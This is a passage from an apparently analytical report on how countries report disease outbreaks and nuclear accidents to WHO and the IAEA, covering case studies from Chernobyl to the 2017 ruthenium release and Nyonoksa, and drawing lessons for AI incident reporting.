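Over-reporting is better than under-reporting, since WHO can discard a report it didn't need but can't assess one it never received. Still, Patel and George warn that unnecessary reports could overburden WHO and its members as the number of threats grows. They also cite critics who want measurable criteria in place of subjective ones such as the risk of trade restrictions. But stricter criteria could lead to missed events. Edelstein, Heymann and colleagues (2012) argued for more prescriptive wording and better training in *Validity of International Health Regulations in Reporting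 Emerging Infectious Diseases*. Patel and George report that the group also wanted any revision to keep missed events to an absolute minimum, because even the existing annex had missed a few.

The survey measured officials' judgment under easy conditions, with the facts on one page and no exports at risk. A WHO audit from the same period found that, in practice, national focal points were "not yet a major source of early information". Haustein and colleagues doubted that the annex was the cause. An official may recognize that an event is notifiable and still not report it.

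### What the 2024 amendments changed

The amendments that took effect in September 2025 changed the list of events officials must consider but kept the 24-hour deadline and the four questions. The flowchart now specifically mentions clusters of severe acute respiratory disease with an unknown or novel cause, a description that fits the first cases of COVID-19. The older wording about unknown causes already covered such clusters, so this change mainly makes the duty harder to overlook.

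The change to polio goes further. The old list covered only the wild virus. The new one also covers strains descended from the weakened virus in oral vaccines, which can regain the ability to paralyse. In a country that rejected the amendments, officials would still have to use the four questions to assess a vaccine-derived case. The amendments also strengthened Article 8, which used to say that a country "may" keep WHO informed of an event it was not obliged to notify and now says "should".

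Each country must also name a National IHR Authority to coordinate how it carries out the rules. The National IHR Focal Point still sends the urgent messages, although one office can do both jobs.

WHO's *Information regarding the amendments to the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2025), a letter to governments, contains new definitions of what counts as a case of each listed disease. These may matter as much as the treaty text. Countries must report influenza when a laboratory confirms a virus with pandemic potential in a sample from a person, even if that person isn't ill. They must also report poliovirus found in wastewater, even if it hasn't paralysed anyone. In the terms used for AI, countries must therefore report hazards as well as incidents.

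COVID-19 is still not on the list of diseases that countries must report to WHO without first assessing them, since the entry for SARS covers only the virus behind the 2003 epidemic. The letter partly fills the gap. According to WHO, countries must notify any event caused by a novel coronavirus, or by a more virulent variant of a known one, and also assess it with the four questions. It isn't clear what the questions add if the country has to notify anyway.

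### Which nuclear accidents must a state report?

The convention's trigger has two parts, a list of facilities and a judgment about the consequences. Article 1, in the copy titled *On early notification* (2019), covers "any nuclear reactor wherever located", which on its face includes reactors on ships and submarines. It also covers:

- plants that make or process nuclear fuel
- sites that manage radioactive waste
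- the transport and storage of fuel and waste
- radioactive isotopes in farming, industry, medicine and research
- isotopes that power spacecraft

A state must report an accident at one of these if a release could matter for radiological safety in another state. A likely release is enough, so the state should not wait for proof. But the convention doesn't say what radiation dose or quantity of material counts as significant. The state where the accident happened makes the first judgment, and if it wants to stay silent, it can argue that the effects abroad will be trivial. Whoever released the ruthenium detected across Europe in 2017 could have made that argument.

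Article 2 of the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident requires states to notify "forthwith" but sets no deadline in hours. A 24-hour deadline would be far too long for an accident whose fallout may reach a neighbour the same day, and officials tend to use the time they are given. But without a deadline, there is no point at which a state that delays is clearly in breach.

The first message can be short. It has to say what kind of accident has happened, when and, where appropriate, exactly where. Article 5 then lists the information that should follow:

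- the facility or activity involved
- the known or assumed cause, and how the accident may develop
- the nature, quantity and composition of the release, and the height that it reaches
- present and forecast weather and water conditions
- measurements of radiation in the environment
- protective measures taken or planned outside the site
- how the release will probably behave over time

The state must report what it has, even if some measurements are missing, and send updates until the emergency ends. Much of the list is meant to help neighbours make their own forecasts. For example, a meteorologist in another country can use the height of the release and the wind to estimate where the fallout will land. Article 4 requires the IAEA to forward the notification immediately to its members and to other states that may be affected.

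The binding duty to report in Article 1 does not mention nuclear weapons. Article 3 says that states "may" report other nuclear accidents, and China, France, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom and the United States declared that they would voluntarily report accidents involving their weapons. This compromise left the most secret facilities outside the binding duty, but it let the military powers join a treaty that governments negotiated within months of Chernobyl. Governments that treat some AI systems as military secrets might ask for a similar exception.

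### The IAEA's alert and learning channels

States send these messages through USIE, the secure website that Japan used after the Ishikawa earthquake. World Nuclear News' *New IAEA system to streamline communications* reports that the IAEA had been developing the system since 2009 and launched it in June 2011, during the response to the Fukushima accident. USIE replaced two sites, one for messages under the nuclear emergency conventions and one for reports of nuclear events, so officials now have only one place to look during an emergency.

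Only officials designated by governments and international organisations can use USIE. They log in with two-factor authentication, and the system encrypts what they send and store. According to IAEA's *USIE*, the system has more than 1,400 registered users, including some at 19 international organisations. Countries can use it for an emergency of any cause, according to IAEA's *IEC information brochure*, so officials don't have to establish whether a release was an accident or an attack before sending a message. If a country notifies WHO of an event that falls within the IAEA's field, Article 6 of the IHR obliges WHO to tell the IAEA immediately.

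Slower reports go to the International Reporting System for Operating Experience, which the IAEA and the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency run jointly to share lessons from nuclear power plants. After an event with lessons for safety, national coordinators submit a report on what happened, why, and what the operator changed. Only participating countries and organisations can read the reports, partly to encourage candour.

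Another learning channel, the Incident and Trafficking Database, has existed since 1995. Countries use it to voluntarily report nuclear and other radioactive material that has been lost, stolen, trafficked or found where it shouldn't be. Although a single missing source may be a local matter, many reports together can show which materials thieves take and how they get them.

A theft may require both a channel for urgent alerts and one for later, fuller reports. If a dangerous radioactive source is stolen, neighbouring countries need an alert while it is missing so that border guards can look for it. An account of how the thief got past the locks can wait until investigators know the answer. The theft of a frontier model's weights would create the same two needs, and a single form would meet neither well.

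### A list, a judgment and a measurement

The tsunami system requires much less of governments during an event. A country agrees in advance to share readings from its seismometers and sea-level gauges, and then sends them continuously, whether or not an earthquake is dangerous. No official has to weigh the consequences of reporting during an emergency. A government could still cut off the data, but it would have to do so deliberately. The closest equivalent for disease would be hospitals sending their records straight to WHO, which few governments would accept. Those records reveal much more about a country and its people than seismic readings do.

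A magnitude threshold also leaves little to argue about. But the magnitude estimate can be wrong, as in Japan in 2011, or magnitude can be the wrong thing to measure, as at Anak Krakatau.

A list of diseases works almost as mechanically once someone has identified the disease, but that may take days. WHO's current definitions of smallpox and SARS, for example, both require laboratory confirmation. A trigger based on judgment can be faster when the danger is new, as in the Ituri alert. But it is also the easiest trigger to evade, and even honest officials may disagree about borderline events.

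The IHR's mix of a list and judgment therefore makes sense. The list removes discretion for a few diseases that experts already know to be dangerous, and the four questions catch events that are not on the list. The same division could work for AI. A confirmed theft of a frontier model's weights could go on a list, because nobody would need to estimate the harm before reporting it. An unfamiliar malfunction would have to be assessed with something like the four questions, and its reporting deadline should run from when somebody first suspects it. If the deadline ran from the end of an assessment, as it does under the IHR, a developer could delay the report by continuing to investigate.

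## Why do countries report late?

A country may report late because nobody has recognised the danger yet, or because local officials are afraid to tell their superiors. National leaders may also know about the danger and decide to hide it. Even when everyone is willing to report, it takes time to check a report and raise an alarm. The delays over Chernobyl, SARS and COVID-19 each had more than one of these causes. The remedy depends on which cause led to the longest delay, since better instruments don't help when a government already knows about the danger.

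### Chernobyl: 68 hours

Reactor 4 at Chernobyl exploded at 01:23 Moscow time on Saturday, 26 April 1986. At first the people in charge did not know how bad it was. Most of the available radiation meters could show no more than 3.6 roentgens an hour, a tiny fraction of the true level near the reactor. The plant's managers told Moscow that the reactor was intact, perhaps partly because they were afraid to say they had lost it. By that evening a government commission had arrived and knew that it was not. On the afternoon of 27 April, buses evacuated the roughly 49,000 inhabitants of Pripyat, the town next to the plant, but the Soviet government still had not told any other country about the accident.

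On Monday morning, a worker's shoes set off a radiation alarm at the Forsmark nuclear plant in Sweden, more than 1,000 km from Chernobyl. Staff suspected a leak at their own plant until they found the same contamination outdoors. The wind direction suggested that it came from the Soviet Union. When Swedish diplomats asked, Soviet officials at first denied knowing of any accident. Soviet television broadcast a statement of a few sentences at about nine that evening, almost 68 hours after the explosion.

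Ignorance can explain at most the first day of that delay. For the other two days, the leadership knew the reactor was open to the air and kept quiet. This broke no notification treaty, because the Early Notification Convention did not yet exist.

### SARS: 87 days

The first known SARS patients fell ill in Guangdong, a province in southern China, in mid-November 2002. According to *Internet and Free Press Are Associated with Reduced Lags*, China's health ministry reported 300 cases and five deaths to WHO on 11 February 2003, and later acknowledged that the outbreak dated back to 16 November, 87 days before the report.

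*Incentives for surveillance and reporting of infectious disease outbreaks* (Malani and Laxminarayan, 2007) says that Guangdong's health authorities told the national ministry about a cluster of SARS cases in November 2002, when doctors could not have known that a few cases of pneumonia were a new disease. If so, much of the delay arose in Beijing. In late February 2003, an infected doctor from Guangdong spent one night in a Hong Kong hotel and infected at least 16 other people, including a tourist from Toronto and a businessman who travelled on to Vietnam. Chinese scientists had found evidence of a new coronavirus that month, but the government kept WHO's teams out of Guangdong until early April.

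China also understated the SARS outbreak in Beijing. In early April 2003 a retired military surgeon, Jiang Yanyong, told journalists that the city's hospitals held far more SARS patients than the health ministry admitted. On 20 April the government dismissed the health minister and Beijing's mayor and sharply raised the official case count. SARS infected 8,096 people worldwide and killed 774. As with Chernobyl, the government had no specific duty to report the outbreak, since the old IHR did not cover new diseases.

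### COVID-19: from a family in Wuhan to a lost month

By 2019 China had a clear duty to report, and WHO had software that searched the news for outbreaks. The chronology below draws on three accounts: *COVID-19* (2021), which the Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response wrote at the request of WHO's member states; a 2020 WHO timeline; and *COVID-19 and China*, which the Congressional Research Service wrote for the US Congress.

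| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 December 2019 | A Wuhan doctor reports a family of three with unexplained pneumonia. A laboratory tells another hospital that its patient has a new coronavirus |
| 30 December | Wuhan's health commission sends hospitals two urgent notices, which leak online within minutes |
| 31 December | The commission publishes a bulletin about 27 cases. WHO learns of the outbreak |
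| 3 January 2020 | Chinese officials brief WHO on 44 cases |
| 5 January | WHO alerts all its member states |
| 11 January | Scientists from Shanghai publish the virus's genome |
| 13 January | Thailand confirms the first case outside China |
| 20 January | China confirms that the virus spreads between people and has infected health workers |
| 23 January | Wuhan locks down. WHO's emergency committee divides evenly on whether to recommend a PHEIC |
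| 30 January | WHO's Director-General declares a PHEIC, with 98 cases in 18 other countries |
| 24 February | A joint mission of WHO and China warns that much of the world is not ready |

Much of the early delay probably arose because doctors didn't yet know there was anything unusual to report. The first patients known at the time fell ill on 1 or 8 December, depending on the account, so it took doctors 19 to 26 days to notice an unusual illness among the usual winter pneumonias. Zhang Jixian, the doctor who reported the family, reasoned that three relatives were unlikely to fall ill together unless the disease was infectious, and her hospital told the district's disease control centre the same day.

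Local authorities then began punishing people who spoke about the outbreak. On 1 January, Wuhan's police announced that they had dealt with eight people for "spreading rumors". Officials at Wuhan Central Hospital rebuked Ai Fen, the head of its emergency department, for sharing a laboratory report, and police made her colleague Li Wenliang sign a letter of reprimand. The city's health commission published no updates during a political meeting from 6 to 10 January. On 11 January it cut its case count from 59 to 41, and the count stayed there until after 16 January, near the end of a second political meeting. This timing suggests, but does not prove, that local officials did not want bad news during the meetings. Wuhan's mayor later said that the law had barred the city from releasing information without permission from higher authorities.

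National officials held back information too. The Associated Press' *China delayed releasing coronavirus info, frustrating WHO* (2020) reports, based on internal documents and emails, that officials withheld the genome for more than a week after several government laboratories had decoded it. It mainly blames strict controls on information and competition within China's public health system. According to Health Policy Watch's *WHO Officials Faced 'Considerable Frustration' With China's Delays*, the same investigation found that WHO waited at least two weeks for detailed patient data. On 12 January, WHO's *COVID-19* (2020) passed on China's assurance that no health workers had caught the disease, although medical staff in Wuhan had been falling ill with similar symptoms since December. The Congressional Research Service considers it unclear who decided to withhold what, so we cannot tell how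 much of these three weeks' delay was due to Wuhan and how much to Beijing.

Even China's first message to WHO is disputed. In April 2020, WHO stated that Wuhan's health commission had "reported" the cluster (WHO, 2020). Two months later, WHO revised its account to say that its own staff had found the commission's bulletin on a website and its software had picked up a news report. WHO's staff then asked China for information, on 1 and 2 January 2020, and received it on 3 January.

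Whether that reply was late depends on when WHO formally requested verification, because the IHR give a country 24 hours to answer such a request. The Congressional Research Service dates the formal request to 1 January, which would make the answer late. The Independent Panel dates it to 3 January and treats the earlier message as an ordinary enquiry, which would make the answer prompt. WHO's emergencies director, Michael Ryan, has supported both versions. In April he said the formal request went out on 1 January, but according to the South China Morning Post he later said China got in touch immediately once WHO asked for verification.

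WHO's caution and procedures also delayed the alarm. It warned that the virus might spread between people, but kept saying there was no clear evidence of it. The Independent Panel thinks WHO should have told countries to assume such spread, as a precaution with any new respiratory virus. The Panel also believes the outbreak probably met the criteria for a PHEIC by 22 January. The committee split because several members wanted more information before choosing between a full alarm and none, and WHO declared a PHEIC a week later.

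Most governments then did little in response to WHO's alarm. The committee had said on 30 January that countries could still stop the virus if they found and isolated cases early and traced their contacts. But in many places concerted action began only in March, after hospitals had started to fill. By 11 March there were 118,000 reported cases in 114 countries. The Panel calls February 2020 "a lost month". It says governments failed to act partly because they didn't understand the threat and partly because waiting seemed less burdensome than acting while nobody knew how bad the disease would be. An earlier report from China would have helped, but governments wasted more time after WHO's alarm than China had taken to confirm that the virus was spreading between people.

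### How long do reports usually take?

These are three of the worst cases. For ordinary outbreaks, Chan and colleagues (2010) measured the delays in 281 outbreaks that WHO had verified between 1996 and 2009. The median delay from the first symptoms or hospital visit was 23 days to discovery and 32 days to public disclosure. Kluberg, Mekaru and colleagues (2016), in *Global Capacity for Emerging Infectious Disease Detection, 1996–2014*, extended the data to 347 outbreaks and found medians of 20 and 32 days. WHO published its own report after a median of 49 days.

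The delay in discovering outbreaks shrank by about 5.5% a year over the period, and the delay in making them public by 2.5%. After the revised IHR took effect in June 2007, countries discovered outbreaks sooner but did not make them public significantly sooner. The improvement in discovery looks even larger when the data are split at 2005, before the new rules applied, so the rules may not have caused it.

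Kluberg and colleagues also sorted the outbreaks by how democratic the country was. They saw no noteworthy trend. However, subtracting one median from the other gives a striking pattern:

| Type of government | Median days to discovery | Median days to publication | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most democratic quarter | 17 | 23 | 6 |
| Second quarter | 23.5 | 32 | 8.5 |
| Third quarter | 35 | 47 | 12 |
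| Least democratic quarter | 10 | 32.5 | 22.5 |

The least democratic countries discovered outbreaks fastest and then took longest to make them public. The difference between two medians is only a rough guide to the typical gap, and the groups may have had different diseases. Still, one would expect this pattern if some governments withhold what they know, and it fits the finding of *Internet and Free Press Are Associated with Reduced Lags* that reports come sooner where the press is free. All these studies probably understate concealment because they include only outbreaks that WHO eventually published, which leaves out any that a government successfully hid.

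The 7-1-7 target covers a different delay. It allows 7 days for detection, 1 for notification and 7 for the first response. *Implementation of the 7-1-7 target for detection, notification, and response* reviewed past public health events in five countries. The medians were 6 days for detection, 0 for notification and 8 for the response. Yet only a minority of events met all three targets, since a country could be quick at one step and slow at another. Most bottlenecks were local, often in clinics.

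The median of zero days for notification covers only reporting within a country, so a government can score well on 7-1-7 without telling WHO anything. COVID-19 would have met the notification target, because Zhang's hospital told the district authorities on the day she raised the alarm, although it would have missed the seven-day target for detection.

Local delays still matter. In *The barriers and enablers of outbreak reporting in the Asia-Pacific region*, field epidemiologists complained of too few staff and poor laboratories as well as politics and bureaucracy. Even when nobody conceals an outbreak, a delay can last until it is too late to contain the disease. In 2009, laboratories in the United States might have identified the new H1N1 influenza a week sooner if they had treated some samples from California as urgent. According to *Did Advances in Global Surveillance and Notification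 Systems Make a Difference in the 2009 H1N1 Pandemic?*, the world could then have been alerted around 18 April, but by that date the virus had already spread throughout Mexico and the United States.

### What a government loses by reporting

When Peru reported cholera in 1991, its neighbours immediately banned its food. Peru lost $790 million in food sales and tourism, according to Malani and Laxminarayan, far more than the epidemic itself cost the country in health care and lost work.

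*Provoking Barriers* (Worsnop, 2017) argues that all countries would be safer if everyone reported outbreaks quickly, and that countries would report more readily if others promised not to overreact. But such a promise isn't credible, because once an outbreak is public, each government wants to protect its own people and be seen doing so. WHO can recommend against trade and travel barriers but cannot punish a country that imposes them. In both the 2009 influenza pandemic and the 2014 Ebola outbreak, close to a quarter of countries imposed barriers against WHO's advice. Worsnop argues that declaring a public health emergency of international concern may make this worse, because it draws attention to the danger without adding a penalty for ignoring WHO. The response to COVID-19 fits her argument. On 30 January 2020, WHO's emergency committee recommended no travel restrictions, and the next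 day the United States barred most foreigners who had recently been in China.

Malani and Laxminarayan model a country that finds an outbreak and chooses whether to tell WHO. If it does, WHO sends medical aid, which makes a full epidemic less likely, but trading partners impose restrictions. The country reports only if the aid saves it at least as much as the restrictions cost it. Unlike WHO, it counts only deaths among its own people, so it may rationally keep quiet about an outbreak that the world badly needs to know about.

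*Incentives for Reporting Infectious Disease Outbreaks* (Malani and Laxminarayan, 2011), the published version of the model, also finds that restrictions imposed before any report can encourage a country to come forward. If neighbours already refuse its meat because they suspect an outbreak, admitting to one loses it little more trade. Better tests may not lead to more reports, because a positive result from an accurate test is more convincing and trading partners respond to it more harshly. These results follow from the model's assumptions, not from observed behaviour.

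### When does reporting pay?

A simple calculation can add the chance that outsiders discover the outbreak anyway. A government that cares only about its own country's losses should report if

R + a × L < n × L + d × P

Here *L* is the loss from a full epidemic, with deaths and illness counted in money. The probability of that epidemic is *a* with foreign aid and *n* without it. Trade and travel restrictions cost a country *R* if it reports the outbreak. If it hides the outbreak, outsiders expose it with probability *d*, and restrictions then cost the country *P*. For simplicity, we assume that an exposed country gets no useful aid. If *d* is zero, the condition becomes Malani and Laxminarayan's.

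Suppose a full epidemic would cost an invented country $2,000 million. The probability of such an epidemic is 30% without aid and 10% with it. Restrictions would cost the country $800 million, whether it reports the outbreak or others expose it. The first row of the table uses these figures and assumes outsiders have no chance of finding out. Each later row changes only the assumptions listed in it. Amounts in the table are in millions of dollars.

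| Situation | Cost of reporting | Cost of silence | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody else can find out | 800 + 200 = 1,000 | 600 | Silence |
| Outsiders have a 60% chance of finding out | 800 + 200 = 1,000 | 600 + 480 = 1,080 | Reporting |
| Aid cuts the risk of an epidemic to 2% | 800 + 40 = 840 | 600 | Silence |
| Countries that report face restrictions of only 300 | 300 + 200 = 500 | 600 | Reporting |
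| Outsiders have a 25% chance, and countries that report face restrictions of 500 | 500 + 200 = 700 | 600 + 200 = 800 | Reporting |

In the first case, the government saves $400 million by keeping quiet. Outside detection changes its choice once the chance of exposure passes 50%. Aid alone never does, because even aid that removed all risk of an epidemic would be worth only $600 million, less than the restrictions cost. The last row shows the most realistic kind of reform, which combines a 25% chance of exposure with milder restrictions. Neither is enough alone, but together they make reporting cheaper than keeping quiet.

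Doubt, by contrast, strengthens the case for silence. If officials think there is an even chance that the outbreak is a false alarm, the expected loss from an epidemic halves, but a report would still bring the same restrictions. In the first case, reporting then costs $900 million (800 + 100) and silence costs $300 million, so the advantage of silence grows from $400 million to $600 million. A government in this position has good reason to delay its report by ordering another round of tests, and it can do so without lying.

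### Omicron and the travel bans

South Africa's experience in 2021 tests the theory, because the country reported even though it could expect to be penalised. On 24 November it told WHO about a new variant of the COVID-19 virus with an unusual number of mutations, later named Omicron. The first known sample dated from 9 November. South African scientists announced the finding publicly on 25 November, and that evening Britain said it would stop flights from South Africa and five of its neighbours. The United States barred most travellers from eight southern African countries from 29 November. Dozens of other governments imposed similar restrictions against WHO's advice. South Africa's foreign ministry complained that the world was punishing the country for being good at genetic sequencing.

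The bans were also poorly targeted. Dutch scientists soon found Omicron in samples from 19 and 23 November, which showed that the variant had reached Europe before South Africa reported it.

South Africa reported the variant despite the risk of penalties, so penalties don't always cause silence. One possible reason is that it had little to gain by staying silent, because laboratories in many countries were sequencing the virus and somebody else would probably have found the variant within days. But this reasoning may have played no part in the decision. The scientists who found the variant belonged to a network that routinely published its data, and officials in Pretoria could not easily have stopped them. We don't know whether South Africa or its neighbours will report next time, and one case can't show whether the travel bans made governments less willing to do so.

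### Do penalties cause silence?

The best evidence comes from *Incentives for Reporting Disease Outbreaks* (Laxminarayan, Reif and Malani, 2014), which studied meningitis reports from 54 African countries to WHO between 1966 and 2002. The incentives to report changed twice in that period. After an outbreak during the 1987 pilgrimage to Mecca, Saudi Arabia required pilgrims to be vaccinated, and countries that sent pilgrims may have feared that reporting cases would draw attention to their citizens. From 1996, a new international scheme offered subsidised vaccine, but only to countries that reported enough cases.

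Compared with the earlier trend, an extra 5.0% of the countries stopped reporting meningitis each year under the Saudi rules. Later, once vaccine was on offer, an extra 6.2% reported it each year. Reporting fell most steeply outside the "meningitis belt", the 21 countries where outbreaks are common. This makes sense if countries were hiding cases, because a country that had an epidemic every few years could not plausibly claim to have none.

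The effect of the penalty is less certain than the effect of the reward. When Laxminarayan and colleagues used measles reports as a comparison, the fall in reporting after the penalty shrank to 3.4% a year and was only weakly significant, while the rise after the reward grew slightly to 6.6%. The number of reporting countries had also peaked in the epidemic year of 1987, so some decline was likely even without the penalty. The vaccine scheme also introduced a standard reporting method, which could explain part of the rise, though the method should have helped most inside the belt and the rise was larger outside it. Laxminarayan and colleagues warn that a study like this can't prove causation.

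Worsnop (2019), in *Concealing Disease*, reached a similar conclusion from much broader data on how promptly countries reported outbreaks from 1996 to 2014. She found that delays came from unwillingness to report as well as from a lack of laboratories and staff. Together with the meningitis study, this makes it likely that fear of penalties sometimes keeps some governments quiet, but it does not support the claim that penalties are the main cause of late reports. Penalties may also slow the discovery of outbreaks. Laxminarayan and colleagues point out that a country with little reason to report an outbreak won't put much effort into looking for one.

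Fear of losing trade explains the delays at Chernobyl and Wuhan less well than one might expect. The records of Chernobyl's first three days and Wuhan's first three weeks show people who were afraid of their superiors, and governments that treated bad news as theirs to release or withhold. Nothing in those records shows officials weighing lost exports. A promise of open borders would not have helped Li Wenliang, who needed protection from the police in his own city. An engineer who discovers a serious failure at an AI company may likewise need protection from their employer, who would be the first able to punish them for reporting it.

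## Who can check a country's account?

A government that reports late may also report falsely, or deny that anything has happened. WHO and the IAEA can question its account, compare it with evidence from elsewhere and sometimes share what they know with other countries. Neither can send investigators to the site of an outbreak or accident unless the government agrees.

### What WHO can do with an unofficial report

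Return to the invented border town where 14 people caught an unexplained pneumonia, and suppose that the health ministry keeps quiet. A local newspaper publishes the story and WHO's analysts find it. Articles 9 and 10 of the IHR, in the amended text that WHO sent to governments in 2024, lay down the next steps:

1. WHO assesses the report and passes it to the country concerned. Before acting on it, WHO must consult the country and try to get the report verified.
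2. If the event could be a PHEIC, WHO must ask the country for verification. The country has 24 hours to reply, or at least to acknowledge the request, and to send whatever public health information is available.
3. WHO offers to help assess the danger. The offer can include foreign experts who support the national authorities in an investigation on the spot.
4. If the country turns the offer down and the risk is great enough, WHO "should" tell other countries what it knows, taking the reluctant country's views into account. Before the 2024 amendments, the word was "may".

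A ministry that wants to stall can acknowledge the request and say that little information is available yet, which outsiders can't easily disprove. It can also leave WHO's offer unanswered, because Article 10 sets no deadline for accepting one. None of these articles provides a penalty for silence, and WHO could not verify about 5% of the events in its log because some governments stayed silent.

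The IHR also define verification narrowly, as "the provision of information by a State Party" confirming the status of an event on its own territory. A foreign laboratory that finds the virus in a traveller has therefore not verified the outbreak in the country the traveller came from, however good its evidence. WHO can still use that evidence to assess the risk.

Article 11 gives countries a modest reason to come forward first. When a country notifies or consults WHO, WHO normally keeps the information from other countries until one of these conditions holds:

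- the Director-General has declared a PHEIC
- WHO has confirmed that the disease or contamination is spreading internationally
- there is evidence that control measures will probably fail, or that the country can't carry them out
- the movement of people or goods calls for international control measures at once

Newspaper reports don't get this protection, although WHO must still consult the country before sharing them. A ministry that notifies WHO therefore keeps more control over who learns of the outbreak, and when, than one that waits for journalists to report it.

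The sources of unofficial reports get less protection, because WHO may keep a source confidential only where this is "duly justified". A doctor in the position of Li Wenliang, whom the Wuhan police reprimanded, would have to trust WHO to decide that confidentiality was justified.

WHO has no right to enter the border town, take samples, read the hospital's records or interview its doctors. When China replied about Wuhan in January 2020, its officials were describing their own outbreak, and the rules gave WHO no independent way to check their account on the ground.

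### What the IAEA can do after a notification

When a state reports a nuclear accident, the IAEA passes the message on, asks for further details and offers help. Until 2011 it did little to interpret what it received. According to PreventionWeb, Elena Buglova, head of the agency's emergency centre, told a meeting that during the Fukushima accident the IAEA had no mandate to tell members how the accident might develop or what the consequences could be. Governments with citizens in Japan had to work this out themselves or rely on allies with nuclear experts.

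In September 2011 the agency's members unanimously endorsed an action plan that changed this. According to the IAEA, members asked it in the plan to give governments and the public clear information on an accident's potential consequences, including a "prognosis of possible scenarios". The agency has since developed tools to assess a reactor's condition, the dose people may receive and the measures that would protect them.

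The new role lets the IAEA say more about an accident but doesn't give it any new way to get information. To judge whether a reactor's fuel will melt, an analyst needs to know the water level, the pressure and which pumps still work, and usually only the operator has that data. If the operator's figures are wrong, the prognosis probably will be too. Radiation monitors abroad can reveal the error, but only after radioactive material has been released.

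The IAEA is better known for its safeguards inspectors, who do enter nuclear sites. Under separate agreements, they count fuel, check seals and review camera footage to verify that governments aren't diverting nuclear material to weapons. These agreements don't entitle them to investigate a leak or decide whether a plant is safe. The five states that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear powers, including Russia, also choose which of their civilian sites to open to inspectors. Even when inspectors have a formal right to enter, a government can keep them out. In 1993 the IAEA demanded a special inspection of two sites in North Korea, which refused and announced that it would leave the treaty.

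### Ruthenium over Europe, 2017

On 2 October 2017 an Italian laboratory told the Ring of Five, an informal network of scientists in 22 countries, that it had found ruthenium-106, a radioactive product of nuclear fission, in the air of Milan. By the end of the day, laboratories in Austria, the Czech Republic and Norway had found it too. The amounts were harmless, but they were spread over such a wide area that the release must have been large. On 7 October the IAEA asked 43 countries for their measurements and for any known source. All of them sent data, but none admitted to an accident.

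In *Airborne concentrations and chemical considerations of radioactive ruthenium* (2019), Masson, Steinhauser and colleagues used more than 1,100 air measurements to rule out several explanations. They estimated the release at about 250 terabecquerels (one terabecquerel is a trillion radioactive decays per second). That is roughly 480 times as much ruthenium-106 as escaped in a 1993 explosion at Tomsk-7, a Siberian plant that reprocesses nuclear fuel.

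| Explanation | Evidence against it |
|---|---|
| A reactor accident | A damaged reactor releases many radioactive substances, but laboratories found only ruthenium in unusual amounts |
| Medical radiation sources melted by mistake | It would have taken at least 25 million of the small sources that doctors use to treat eyes |
| A satellite that burned up with a ruthenium battery | Mountain stations measured less ruthenium than nearby stations lower down, and space organisations knew of no missing satellite |
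| A leak in Romania, which had the highest readings | Many Romanian stations detected the cloud at once, so it had already spread to about the width of the country, some 600 km |

The remaining possible source was a plant that reprocesses spent nuclear fuel. The cloud had crossed Romania from east to west, and wind models traced it back to the southern Urals in Russia around 25 and 26 September. Mayak, one of the world's largest nuclear complexes, is in that region, and Masson and colleagues call it "a likely candidate".

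*Non-natural ruthenium isotope ratios of the undeclared 2017 atmospheric release* (Hopp, Zok and colleagues, 2020) later narrowed down the origin of the fuel by comparing an air filter used in Vienna during the episode with four others from before and after it. Uranium and plutonium produce different proportions of ruthenium's stable isotopes when they split, so these proportions show what kind of fuel the ruthenium came from and how long that fuel spent in a reactor. The ruthenium on the Vienna filter matched spent fuel from a type of Russian-designed civilian power reactor whose fuel Mayak routinely reprocesses, and did not match fuel used to make plutonium for weapons.

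Russian officials disputed the conclusion about Mayak, saying there had been no incident, and a Russian inspector who visited in November 2017 reported nothing abnormal. The officials also argued that a leak there would have contaminated the surrounding soil far more than anyone had found. This argument has some merit, because Masson and colleagues accept that the measured contamination was lower than one might expect from a major release. But few people had taken samples. A French group that tested the soil that December could not get within about 16 km of the site, and one of its eight samples contained raised levels of ruthenium.

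A Russian nuclear institute invited foreign experts to join a commission, which met twice in 2018. Russia was more open than the Soviet Union had been in the first days after Chernobyl, but this openness didn't extend to the site. According to ENSREG's *2017*, a statement by Europe's nuclear safety regulators, the foreign experts asked whether they could take measurements there and received no positive answer. The commission ended without agreeing on a source.

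The outside evidence was therefore enough to establish that a large release had occurred, roughly where it began and what kind of plant it came from, but not what went wrong or how much radiation the workers received. Masson and colleagues think the release may have happened while Mayak was making a powerful radioactive source for a physics experiment in Italy. The ruthenium came from unusually fresh fuel, which such a source would have required, and Mayak cancelled the order soon afterwards. This explanation is plausible, but only Mayak's records could confirm it.

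No state has accepted responsibility for the ruthenium release. In *Ruthenium 106 in the ambient air in France*, the French nuclear regulator ASN treats the Early Notification Convention as having required a report to the IAEA. That is debatable, because nobody outside Russia was in danger.

No country admitted to a release in June 2020 either, when Estonia, Finland and Sweden measured slightly raised levels of ruthenium and caesium. The IAEA asked other countries whether they knew of a cause, and whether it could name them when it described their answers to journalists and other governments (IAEA, 2020). More than 40 countries replied that nothing on their territory could explain the readings. *Low Levels of Radioisotopes Detected in Europe* (IAEA, 2020) concludes that a reactor was the likely source but gives no location, because the agency depends on the country where the release occurred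 to provide it.

### The explosion at Nyonoksa, 2019

On 8 August 2019 an explosion at a naval missile range near Nyonoksa, on Russia's White Sea coast, killed at least five people. Russia's defence ministry said no radiation had escaped. Officials in the nearby city of Severodvinsk reported a brief rise in radiation, then removed the notice from their website. Russia's weather agency later put the peak at 1.78 microsieverts an hour, about 16 times the normal level but less than passengers receive on a long flight.

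The CTBTO, which runs the global network for detecting nuclear tests, announced on 10 August that four of its stations had recorded an event that coincided with the explosion. Its seven radiation stations in Russia should have helped identify what had escaped, but some stopped sending data, starting two days after the accident. *Russian Weapons Accident Raises Nuclear Concerns* (Webb, 2019) reports that only two of the seven were sending data by 13 August. Russia blamed "communication and network issues".

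Arms Control Wonk's *The Odds of Simultaneous Multiple Independent Detector Failures* (2019) questioned whether so many stations could have failed at once by chance. If each station were down 5% of the time, independently of the others, the chance of at least five of the seven being down on a given day would be about 1 in 166,000. The failures therefore almost certainly had a common cause. It could have been an order to stop transmitting or a fault in a shared network, and the calculation doesn't show which. William Tobey, a former US nuclear security official, told the Associated Press only that the failures were "at least an odd coincidence".

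By 20 August two more stations were transmitting again. The CTBTO's head said that two stations were sending the data they had missed, and praised Russia's "excellent cooperation". The same day, Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, said that sending the data was voluntary and that the accident was none of the CTBTO's business (The Moscow Times, 2019). He had a point, since the treaty behind the network has never entered into force and nobody thought Russia had tested a nuclear bomb.

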